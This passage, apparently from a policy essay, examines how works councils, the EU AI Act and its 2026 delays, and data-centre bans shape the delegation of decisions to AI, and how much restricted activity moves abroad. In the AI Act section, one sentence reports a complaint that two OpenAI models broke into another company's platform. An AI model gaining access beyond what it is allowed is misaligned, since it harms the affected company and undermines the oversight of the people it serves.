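*Globalization, Redistribution, and the Size of Government*, a study of about 100 democracies from 1970 to 2015, finds that more open economies have bigger governments, but that trade shifts taxation from capital to labour. *Taxing capital and labor when both factors are imperfectly mobile internationally* (d'Albis and Bénassy-Quéré, 2021), a study of 29 OECD countries from 1997 to 2017, concludes that this race to the bottom in capital taxation mainly affects countries that export capital. Governments have thus found it easier to maintain the size of their welfare states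 than to choose who pays for them. A country could probably raise the money to support people displaced by AI, but it might struggle to collect it from the companies that had profited.

### Rodrik's trilemma

Rodrik argues more broadly that a country can have any two of deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democratic politics, but cannot fully have all three at once. He first set out this trilemma in 2000 and developed it in *The Globalization Paradox* (2011).

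Deep integration requires low tariffs and the removal of other costs that national borders add to business, including those caused by differences between national rules. A state that integrates deeply and keeps its sovereignty has to adopt the rules that foreign investors and traders want, whatever its voters prefer. Countries that want both deep integration and democracy have to make rules together in a larger body, and each gives up its final say. Countries that want to keep national democracy must accept shallower integration. Rodrik's model for this choice is the system that Western countries built after 1945, when they lowered tariffs but kept controls on the movement of capital.

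Suppose voters require a person to make the final decision on every bank loan. Under deep integration, foreign banks that use software to approve loans could serve the country's customers under their home countries' rules, and domestic banks would ask for the same freedom. The country could keep its rule by refusing those banks entry, or persuade its partners to adopt a common rule.

Rodrik's trilemma is not absolute, because countries can have some economic integration, some national sovereignty and some democracy at once. Members of the European Union share many market rules but still run different pension systems and labour laws. Hall and Soskice would add that integration rewards some national rules, so voters and investors need not disagree about them. Rodrik's constraint matters most for rules that make firms less competitive but that voters still want.

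### Change beneath the same names

The German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck thinks Germany's institutions have eroded much further than Hall and Soskice expected. In *Re-Forming Capitalism* (2009) he traced gradual change in collective bargaining, unions and employers' associations, social policy, public finance and corporate governance. The old system weakened without any government abolishing it. Firms left their associations, unions lost members and banks sold their industrial shareholdings, and each change made the next easier. About three quarters of west German employees worked under a collective agreement in the late 1990s, but only about half of all German employees did by the early 2020s.

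Hall and Soskice had anticipated some of this. Large firms with international supply chains had become so sensitive to stoppages that they no longer wanted to lock out workers during pay disputes. Employers' associations then found it harder to resist high pay claims, and smaller firms began to leave the associations. Hall and Soskice expected the two sides to negotiate a new balance, as they had after earlier shocks.

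Streeck doubts this because, in his account, the system worked by imposing obligations on employers who didn't want them. Unions and the state made it hard for firms to pay low wages or dismiss people, and firms responded by training their workers and selling better products. If he is right, employers will leave such arrangements when they can, even those that have served them well.

Lucio Baccaro and Chris Howell argue that an institution can keep its form while its function changes. In a 2011 article, they combined figures for 15 rich countries from 1974 to 2005 with case studies of six, and found a common trend towards giving employers more freedom over pay, working conditions and dismissal. German industry agreements, for instance, still exist, but many now contain clauses that let a firm pay less or demand longer hours if its own workforce agrees. A works council may sign because management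 is threatening to move production to Poland. A count of works councils and industry agreements would not show this change.

In *Varieties of Liberalization and the New Politics of Social Solidarity* (2014), the American political scientist Kathleen Thelen accepts that liberalisation is widespread but argues that its results differ between countries. She describes three paths. The US has weakened collective protection generally. Germany has kept much of it for skilled workers in manufacturing, while insecure jobs have spread in services. Denmark lets firms dismiss people easily but gives the unemployed generous benefits and retraining, so workers carry less of the risk.

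Baccaro and Howell measure how freely employers can act, while Thelen is more interested in who bears the burden, so both can be right. With AI, the Danish path could protect the incomes of people whom firms replace with software. But it would do little to keep people in charge of decisions, because that requires somebody with the power to refuse.

### One AI system in two factories

Germany's Works Constitution Act gives workers some of that power. Two hypothetical factories make machine parts, each with 300 employees. The one near Stuttgart has a works council, while the one in Peoria, Illinois, has neither a works council nor a union. Both buy the same AI system, which ranks job applicants and draws up shift rosters from data on each worker's past performance.

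The German employer has to inform the council during planning. The council may bring in an expert at the employer's expense, and since 2021 an expert has counted as necessary when the council has to assess AI. The employer then needs the council's agreement for the rosters, because the act gives the council an equal say over when shifts begin and end and over technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, either side can call in a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair. The committee's decision is binding. An employer that switches the system on without agreement risks a court order to switch it off.

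Similarly, the firm needs the council's approval for its hiring guidelines, and the 2021 reform made clear that this includes guidelines drawn up with AI. The council can also object to an individual appointment, but only for reasons listed in the act.

These powers have limits. The council can demand compensation for workers who lose their jobs in a major reorganisation, but cannot forbid the reorganisation. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the employer could not see the data and so could not use it for monitoring. Employees must also choose to elect a council, and only about two in five in the private sector have done so.

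In Peoria, management can install the system as soon as it has paid for it. Federal law bans discrimination in hiring, and since January 2026 Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. Chicago requires many employers to announce shifts 14 days ahead. None of these rules gives workers a say in whether or how the firm uses the software. The firm couldn't simply create a German-style works council, because the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to dominate or finance a labour organisation.

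Hall and Soskice's theory implies that the American factory would adopt the system sooner and change more at once. It might let the software set the rosters, cut the planning staff and undo the changes if the results were poor. The German factory would take months longer and end up with a written agreement, which might bar the use of performance scores in dismissals and let a supervisor overrule a roster. But its workers would have less reason to hide information from the software or work around it, so the system might perform better once running. The German firm might also test its more radical ideas at an American subsidiary.

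If these predictions hold, the works council is a democratic brake that can survive competition. It slows delegation and keeps people involved, but it also benefits the employer to the extent that the employer still needs its workers' cooperation.

### If firms stop needing skilled workers

Suppose that skilled workers suggest improvements worth €5 million a year to the Stuttgart factory, and that secure jobs, apprenticeships and negotiations cost it €3 million, leaving a gain of €2 million. If AI could produce half of those improvements without the workers, their contribution would be worth €2.5 million, and the same arrangement would lose the firm €500,000 a year. As this invented example shows, an employer could turn against the system without any change in the law or in foreign competition.

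Complementarity would then speed up the decline. A firm that needs fewer specialists takes on fewer apprentices and has less reason to pay for an employers' association that supervises training. With fewer members, the association finds it harder to keep pay consistent across the industry, and the remaining firms are more likely to lose the workers they train. Hall and Soskice describe the same sequence starting from financial deregulation. They also expect coalitions of employers and workers to defend coordinated institutions, and those coalitions exist because both sides have invested in specialised skills.

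AI could instead make skilled workers more valuable. Someone has to notice when the software has planned a job that the machines can't do, and people who know the factory are best able to do that. If checking AI requires years of experience on the shop floor, employers have more reason to keep these workers' trust. This would last only as long as people remained better than other software at finding the mistakes.

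The works council's legal rights would not lapse when employers stopped benefiting from them. Unions and voters could defend those rights for their own sake, but they would have to oppose employers who had once supported them. Mistaken deregulation would also be hard to reverse. Hall and Soskice argue that a coordinated economy can deregulate fairly easily, whereas a liberal one struggles to build coordination even with the right laws, because its firms and unions lack the long experience of one another that coordination requires.

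## The case that a large market can make its AI rules apply abroad

A foreign company that wants customers in a large, rich market has to follow that market's rules. If making one version of its product costs less than making two, the company may follow those rules everywhere, so a law in one place can change what people buy in another. Competition would then spread restrictions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect it to erode them. For AI, the most likely source of such rules is the European Union (EU), which has about 450 million fairly rich consumers and a broad law, the AI Act, that entered into force in August 2024.

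### From California to Brussels

The American political scientist David Vogel described this pattern in *Trading Up* (1995) and called it the California effect. Under US law, only California can seek permission to set its own exhaust standards for new cars, and other states may then adopt them. Carmakers couldn't afford to lose Californian buyers, so they built cleaner cars. Once they had paid for the engineering, they had less reason to resist the same standards elsewhere. German carmakers that already met American limits even supported stricter ones in Europe, where some of their competitors had not yet made that investment.

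Vogel contrasted this with the way American states compete for company registrations, a contest that Delaware won with laws that suit managers. A business can register in Delaware without moving any employees. But a car sold in California has to meet the state's standard, so a carmaker can't avoid it by moving its factory.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, applied the idea to the EU. In what she calls the Brussels effect, firms worldwide follow EU rules because they want access to its market and making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies apply EU standards to everything they sell, from a de jure effect, in which other governments write similar standards into law. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had both effects. Apple and Google adopted its standards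 worldwide, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

### When one product is cheaper than two

A company that faces European rules has three options, and simple arithmetic shows when it will choose each. Let π be its profit in Europe before it pays for compliance, and c the cost of complying there. Let d be the extra cost of keeping a separate European version, and w what the company would lose elsewhere by following the European rules worldwide. Its profits from each option, compared with staying out of Europe, are:

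one version for the whole world: π − c − w

a separate European version: π − c − d

no European version: 0

The Brussels effect therefore requires w to be less than d, and c + w to be less than π. Suppose π is €500 million, c is €100 million, d is €80 million and w is €30 million. One worldwide version earns €370 million and a separate European one earns €320 million, so the rules spread. If software makes it easy to treat Europeans differently and d falls to €5 million, the separate version earns €395 million and the rules stay in Europe. If c rises to €600 million, it exceeds π and the company leaves the European market.

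The loss w can also be negative. Bradford thinks customers may prefer AI that meets high standards because they trust it more easily. A company that expected this would follow the European rules everywhere, even if making a separate version cost nothing.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, and its government must be able to enforce rules and willing to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, which she calls an inelastic target. Companies must also find it hard to supply that market separately from others (non-divisibility).

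Europe's size gives companies a strong reason to keep selling there, but they can do so and still hold back one product. If Apple leaves an AI feature off European iPhones, it loses only the sales that the feature would have added. The profit at stake can therefore be small even in a huge market.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. But Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers began.

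National governments, which enforce most of the other rules, are behind schedule. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact. In the same article, Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complains that the EU learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into another AI company's platform.

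The act is strict in places. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. It also regulates "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers, and requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively. This oversight requirement is the act's most direct limit on delegation. Yet Crum finds few firm rules outside the bans. Providers of high-risk systems largely certify themselves, and the act leaves the detail to technical standards. Foreign companies and legislatures will find it hard to copy a rule whose content is still undecided. Strictness also weakens the Brussels effect, because a stricter rule raises both c and w and gives companies more reason to follow it only in Europe.

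The EU's AI Act does well on inelastic targets, because companies can't escape its rules by relocating. A French start-up that moves to San Francisco still has to comply if it wants French customers. But the act covers only AI that affects Europe. A Californian laboratory can use a powerful model for its own research without selling it in Europe, and the act exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes. A rule about European sales therefore gives little help to a country worried about dangerous AI anywhere in the world.

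Non-divisibility is the weakest of the five conditions for AI. Crum notes that suppliers can easily tailor AI applications to different markets, and he cites the policy researcher Alex Engler's observation that many phone apps already come in national versions. When the EU required a common charging socket, Apple put USB-C on its phones worldwide because a second socket would have meant a second hardware design, whereas it can switch off an AI assistant according to the customer's location.

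Whether a rule takes effect abroad also depends on what it regulates. Training a leading model a second time for Europe would be extremely expensive, so European rules about training or safety tests could well affect the version that everyone uses. Rules about how people use a model are much easier to confine to Europe. For example, a bank can keep loan officers in charge of decisions in Madrid while letting the same software decide in Miami. Most of Europe's limits on delegating decisions to AI are rules about use, so they are less likely to spread abroad.

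### How the act reaches foreign companies

The AI Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever that provider is based. It also applies to foreign providers and users of AI when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*.

Without the rule on output, a European company could avoid the act by sending the work abroad. Suppose a retailer in Lyon pays a firm in Bangalore to rank its job applicants with AI. The software stays outside Europe, but the act covers the Indian firm because the retailer uses the ranking in Europe. The European Commission's *Recital 22* gives a similar case and says the rule is meant to prevent circumvention.

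The recital, which explains the law, covers output "intended to be used" in the Union, while Article 2 requires only that somebody uses it there. The difference could matter to a recruiter in Chicago who uses AI to score an applicant for an American client. If the client's Paris office later relies on that score, Article 2 might cover the recruiter even though the recital's wording does not.

Foreign providers of general-purpose models must also appoint a representative in the EU, which gives regulators someone to contact but no money to seize. Some developers, such as China's Moonshot AI and Z.ai, offer their models as free downloads. A fine or a sales ban would have less force against a developer with few assets in Europe, and Europeans would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

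### What companies did

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories can show that they comply with the act by following the code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the code for "overreach".

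Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act, according to Euronews (2025). Meta must still comply with the law, but it has given up the easiest way of showing that it does. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, and neither Moonshot nor Z.ai is on the current one.

These signatures are good evidence that most large American developers want to stay in Europe, but weaker evidence of a Brussels effect, because signing brings benefits within Europe. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, so they might have run similar tests without it.

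Other companies kept products out of the EU. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not be available on iPhones and iPads there, and gave no date for its release. It was the second such delay for Apple's AI features (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The dispute concerned the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give competitors equal access.

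Apple complained that it would have to open users' data to any company's assistant without essential protections, and said the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual 18-month launch. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption and that the decision not to launch in the EU was Apple's alone (ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026)). Either way, Apple chose to offer less in Europe rather than make a change worldwide.

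Companies delayed or blocked 11% of advanced language-model releases in Europe compared with the US, according to a study by the research group GovAI, reported in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). Most releases therefore arrived without such a delay, though the figure doesn't show whether European rules changed them. The study attributes the delays to data protection rules, which is a problem for the theory because the GDPR is its best digital example. Companies that once applied the GDPR worldwide now sometimes respond to it by leaving Europe out of their releases.

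### What Europe postponed

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital laws, including a "digital omnibus" to amend the AI Act. The European Parliament approved the AI part in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). It took effect on July 27 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied.

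| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
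| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

The omnibus also softened some duties. Companies must support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. The omnibus also removed machinery from the act's direct scope, although the Commission can add AI requirements to the separate law on machines.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. But when member states gave their final approval, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called the regulation a step towards "a more competitive European Union" (EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*). Fear of losing business probably contributed, though a government would have had reason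 to wait for the missing standards even without foreign competitors.

The changes disappointed people who wanted real deregulation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act too demanding on high-risk systems and thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. But the rules that would keep people able to overrule AI in hiring, lending and schools will now apply 16 months later than planned.

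### Pressure from Washington

The US government has used trade to press for looser European digital rules. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign taxes, fines and regulations that burdened American technology companies. In August he threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports. That month Bertuzzi reported that the Trump administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice. In November, days after the Commission proposed the omnibus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, whose services in the US could face fees or restrictions.

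Most of these complaints concerned digital taxes, competition rules and the policing of online content, and fewer targeted the AI Act. Crum writes that American pressure helped lead the Commission to consider pausing the act, but so did pressure from European companies and politicians. In July 2025, companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral asked for a two-year delay.

The final law fits the European complaints better than the American ones. It kept the date for the rules on general-purpose models, which fall heavily on American developers, and postponed rules that also burden thousands of European businesses. In June 2026 the Commission refused Apple its exemption. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent general-purpose model providers their first formal requests for information on August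 24. American threats may have made Europe more cautious, but by late 2026 they had not stopped enforcement.

### Four possible outcomes

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or try to evade the rules. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates it, and companies that find the result too costly can leave. Because every government plays this game while competing with others for investment and influence, the world could end up in any of four states:

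| Outcome | What it means | What pushes towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion | Compliance is cheap, scale matters little, and governments want to avoid conflict |
| Harmonisation | Governments agree on common rules or recognise one another's | Differences become so expensive that companies ask for common rules |
| Unilateral imposition | Companies adopt one powerful jurisdiction's rules worldwide | That jurisdiction regulates early and strictly, separate versions are expensive, and other governments don't push back |
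| Fragmentation | Companies build separate products or abandon some markets | Governments see AI as vital to security or identity and accept the cost |

Governments face a trade-off that Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes as one between arbitrage and fragmentation. If a country tolerates evasion, companies exploit the differences between its rules and its neighbours', but if it closes every gap, they lose the savings of serving the world with one product. Groups of like-minded countries might escape this trade-off by agreeing on rules among themselves.

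Lancieri and colleagues expected "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on their own rules in areas such as computing and training data but cooperate where both sides gain. They thought a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. Events since then mostly support these predictions, although the code of practice shows that large developers will accept a European framework when it places little burden on them. They also warned that harmonisation could mean weak rules everywhere if companies persuade enough governments to adopt them.

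### The AI Act as an experiment

Crum offers a rival account, experimentalist governance, which he takes from the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this account, governments share broad goals, such as safety and innovation, but don't know which methods work. Each tries its own, watches the others and copies what seems to succeed, without anyone setting the rules for all of them.

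Several features of the AI Act fit this description. The Act leaves national authorities to supervise most high-risk uses but puts general-purpose models under a single office in Brussels, and Crum thinks one approach may eventually displace the other. Companies and outside experts helped write the code of practice. A provider is likely to be fined only after a long exchange in which it can respond and correct the problem. On this view, the omnibus was an ordinary revision based on experience, and its preamble describes it in much the same way.

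This reading fits almost too many cases, since a government that gave in to foreign pressure could describe its retreat in the same words. It also assumes that other governments want to learn from Europe, which was not obviously true of the US in 2025. But it explains how the act could be useful abroad without becoming a world standard. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also singles out risky uses and makes large foreign providers appoint a local representative, but it differs from the European law in many other ways.

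### What would settle the question

The clearest test would be a European order to change a particular model, because a request for information doesn't oblige a provider to alter anything. If the AI Office orders a developer to correct a fault, the developer can change the model worldwide, change it only for Europe or withdraw it there. Testers in Berlin and Boston could compare the results. A worldwide change would be evidence of the Brussels effect only if the company would not have made it anyway. If developers that sell little in Europe made the same change at the same time, the order may not have been the cause.

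Evidence for the de jure effect would come from other countries' legislatures. Similar wording in their laws is not enough, because two parliaments can respond to the same problem independently. If countries with laws like the AI Act postponed their high-risk rules after the EU did, that would suggest they were following the EU, though toward less restraint.

Nobody can run the test for human oversight before December 2027. Researchers could then visit a multinational company that must let its European recruiters overrule its hiring software, and check whether its recruiters in Texas can too.

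## How much restricted activity moves elsewhere

Nobody seems to have measured how much activity moves elsewhere in response to a rule that keeps people in charge of decisions. The closest evidence comes from governments that restricted something else, such as data centres, a single chatbot, tests of driverless cars or research on embryonic stem cells. Some activity did move in these cases, but it is easy to attribute too much of that movement to the restrictions, because the places that gained were often growing quickly anyway and many restrictions affected few of the projects in their area.

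### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and did not resume until 2022. The island is short of land, and data centres were using about 7% of its electricity. Before the pause, Singapore had been adding roughly 150 megawatts of capacity a year. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, had hardly any data centres when the pause began. By early 2024 its pipeline exceeded 1,500 megawatts, although much of that was at an early stage and might never open.

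Some of this was probably leakage. The Chinese operator GDS announced a campus in Johor in 2021, when Singapore was approving no new ones, and Johor is close enough to serve Singaporean customers with hardly any delay. But if Singapore gave up 450 megawatts over three years, dividing Johor's whole pipeline by that loss gives a leakage rate of 3.3, which is far too high because it treats every project in Johor as a result of the pause.

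The same numbers can show how much of Johor's pipeline could have been projects that Singapore turned away, even if every one of them had gone to Johor:

| Assumption about Singapore without the pause | Capacity it gave up | Largest possible share of Johor's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 150 megawatts a year for three years | 450 MW | 30% |
| The same for five years, less the 80 MW it awarded in 2023 | 670 MW | 45% |
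| Twice the earlier pace for three years | 900 MW | 60% |

Even on generous assumptions, at least 40% of the pipeline was not displaced from Singapore. All of it could have been displaced only if Singapore would otherwise have approved 500 megawatts a year, more than three times its earlier pace, when its government was already worried about land and electricity.

Johor also had cheaper land and electricity, and from about 2023 Chinese and American companies wanted large sites for AI. Training an AI model doesn't require a site near its users, so these companies had little reason to pay Singapore's prices. Some of the business Singapore turned away probably also went to Tokyo, Jakarta or the Indonesian island of Batam.

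If half of the missing 450 megawatts went to Johor, the leakage rate was 0.5 and leakage explains 15% of the pipeline. That seems plausible, but the data would fit almost any rate between 0 and 1. The rate could even exceed 1 if the first arrivals brought power lines and contractors that attracted companies with no interest in Singapore. Comparing Johor with the area around Kuala Lumpur, which has similar costs but is much farther from Singapore, would give a better estimate.

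Singapore has let data centres back in slowly. It awarded about 80 megawatts of capacity in 2023 and invited bids for at least 200 more in December 2025. Its pause could push projects into Johor only while Johor was willing to accept them, and Johor has since set limits of its own. A state committee formed in 2024 rejected nearly 30% of applications in its first few months, and in November 2025 the state stopped approving the kinds of data centre that use the most water for cooling.

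### Data-centre bans in the United States

On July 14, 2026, New York froze permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Towns and counties were already passing their own bans. Burke counted more than 300 bans in late June and more than 500 by the start of August (*Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback*). The newsletter Interconnected counted only 183 by August, up from 55 in April, so the totals depend heavily on what each tracker includes.

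Aton describes most local moratoria as pauses while officials write standards. The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback* adds that many other local measures are rules on noise, water or distance from neighbours, which developers can design around.

The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide for people who want tighter control of data centres, warns that developers may respond to a local ban by moving to a neighbouring district with weaker protections. It therefore calls for states to take a larger role.

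The best evidence on how many projects the bans affect comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data-centre construction. Its analyst Maya Barkin checked individual projects against the local restrictions. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, September 2026) estimates that roughly 20 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in restricted areas but only 1.5 gigawatts faced delay. Barkin's October update, cited by *The Economist*, put the delayed capacity at about 2.3 of 21 gigawatts, or 11%. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that three projects accounted for all the delayed capacity.

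The other 18.7 gigawatts could go ahead as planned because some developers already had legal protection and others wouldn't need the frozen approval until after the pause had expired. Some other bans, adopted or proposed, covered places with little or no development to stop. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, found no data centres in four Indiana counties that had adopted moratoria. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban in April, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there. A data centre opening next door to one of these places is no evidence that a ban pushed it there.

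The three delayed projects might not have moved either. Barkin measured delay, and a project that opens a year late on the same site has a leakage rate of 0. If all three moved elsewhere in full, the rate would be 1, but their 2.3 gigawatts would be only about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expected to come online in 2027.

Large projects are hard to move once they are under way. It can take more than four years to get from buying land to opening a data centre, and a developer that moves has to repeat much of that work. Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, has stayed in the county despite permit trouble and organised local opposition. In March 2026 the state refused to let a gas pipeline for the campus cross state land. In April Oracle withdrew its applications for gas turbines and applied to use fuel cells instead, but these needed the same pipeline. SemiAnalysis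 now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029, although Oracle had promised delivery in the first half of 2027.

Barkin's audit covers known projects, so it would miss a company's decision to rule out counties with bans before filing anything. Much of the relocation that the AI Now Institute worries about probably happens this way. SemiAnalysis had also been arguing since June that moratoria matter little, so it had some stake in the result.

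Newspaper reports could also overstate how much activity moves, because developers announce many more data centres than they will build. By April 2026 Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of data-centre demand there to be phantom. If a developer applies to build a single data centre in several counties and builds it in one without a ban, local papers could report one project lost in a county with a ban and another gained next door. But the ban caused a move only if the developer would otherwise have built in the county that imposed it.

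### The pause in Texas

Barkin's October figure excludes a much larger restriction in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott had wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development", but on August 3, 2026, he ordered the grid operator ERCOT to stop connecting new data centres until it had audited their power and water plans and their use of tax breaks. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that on September 21 he also told the state's environmental agency, TCEQ, to stop issuing them permits.

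Without the September order, developers could have avoided the August pause without leaving Texas. A developer that can't connect to the grid can generate its own electricity, and Amazon is already backing a gas plant in Pecos County that could supply one campus with up to 7.65 gigawatts. The September order closed this route because gas plants need air permits from TCEQ.

Enforcement took longer. The advocacy group Public Citizen identified at least six permits for data-centre construction sites that TCEQ had approved after Abbott's order. The agency said on October 20 that it had suspended them (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*).

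Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that the energy research firm BNEF estimated the August audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts. That is more than twenty times Barkin's figure for the local bans, but it may include many projects that were years from opening. Barkin and colleagues expected Texas to add about 18 gigawatts, close to 30% of the 62.2 gigawatts they forecast for the whole country in 2028.

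ERCOT aims to file its audit on December 10, but that won't restart permits by itself. Barkin and colleagues think some projects could have enough slack in their schedules for a short pause. If the freeze continued until the legislative session ends on May 31, 2027, it would last about eight months in total.

Texas could become the best American test of leakage. Construction has not started on most of the capacity due in 2028, so developers could still choose another state. Researchers could check whether Oklahoma and Louisiana gain more than states too far away to attract the same projects. However, a shift of a few gigawatts out of Texas may be hard to detect amid global growth. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, about as much as it had built in all the years up to 2024.

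### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI had responded to those concerns. The ban came without warning, so two economists could study what happened when people suddenly lost the tool.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Their data came from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT and then recovered.

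This result covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. The chance that a programmer published one on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. The fall appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced these results with a study of more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, and a small fall in their routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose. Beginners may have lost more time to ChatGPT's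 wrong answers than they saved with its right ones. Current models are far better at programming, so a ban now could have a very different effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for evidence that people got round Italy's ChatGPT ban. Their 2023 paper found that, compared with a weighted mix of other European Union countries, Italians searched Google more often for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from. By 2024 they called their evidence on circumvention tentative. Someone who searches for a VPN may not go on to use ChatGPT, and programmers could legally switch to other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant.

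A programmer in Milan who reaches ChatGPT through a Dutch server evades Italy's ban, but the activity hasn't moved abroad because the programmer is still in Italy. Evasion reduces the ban's effect at home without increasing real use elsewhere. A researcher relying on the company's location records might see Italian use fall and Dutch use rise by the same amount, and wrongly conclude that the leakage rate was 1, meaning that all the lost Italian use had moved abroad.

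### Uber's move to Arizona

Uber's test cars are a clearer case of a company leaving to avoid a rule. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the testing permit that California required. The permit cost $150, but it also obliged companies to report crashes and the occasions when a human driver had to take over. Uber argued that it didn't need a permit because a person sat behind the wheel of each car. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and the next day Uber sent its cars by truck to Arizona, which required no special permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them.

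If all 16 went there, the leakage rate was 1. But 20 other companies already had California permits, which suggests that the rule itself was not driving testing out of the state. Uber also received a permit in March 2017. People remember Uber because it moved, so a leakage rate based on its cars alone would be a poor guide to the companies that stayed.

In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators mainly blamed the operator, who had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber's safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight. California's rules might not have prevented the crash, since they relied heavily on what companies reported. Arizona suspended Uber's tests that month, and Uber soon ended them there for good.

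### Limits on stem cell funding

Research can also move without anyone relocating. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. American scientists could still create new lines with private or state money.

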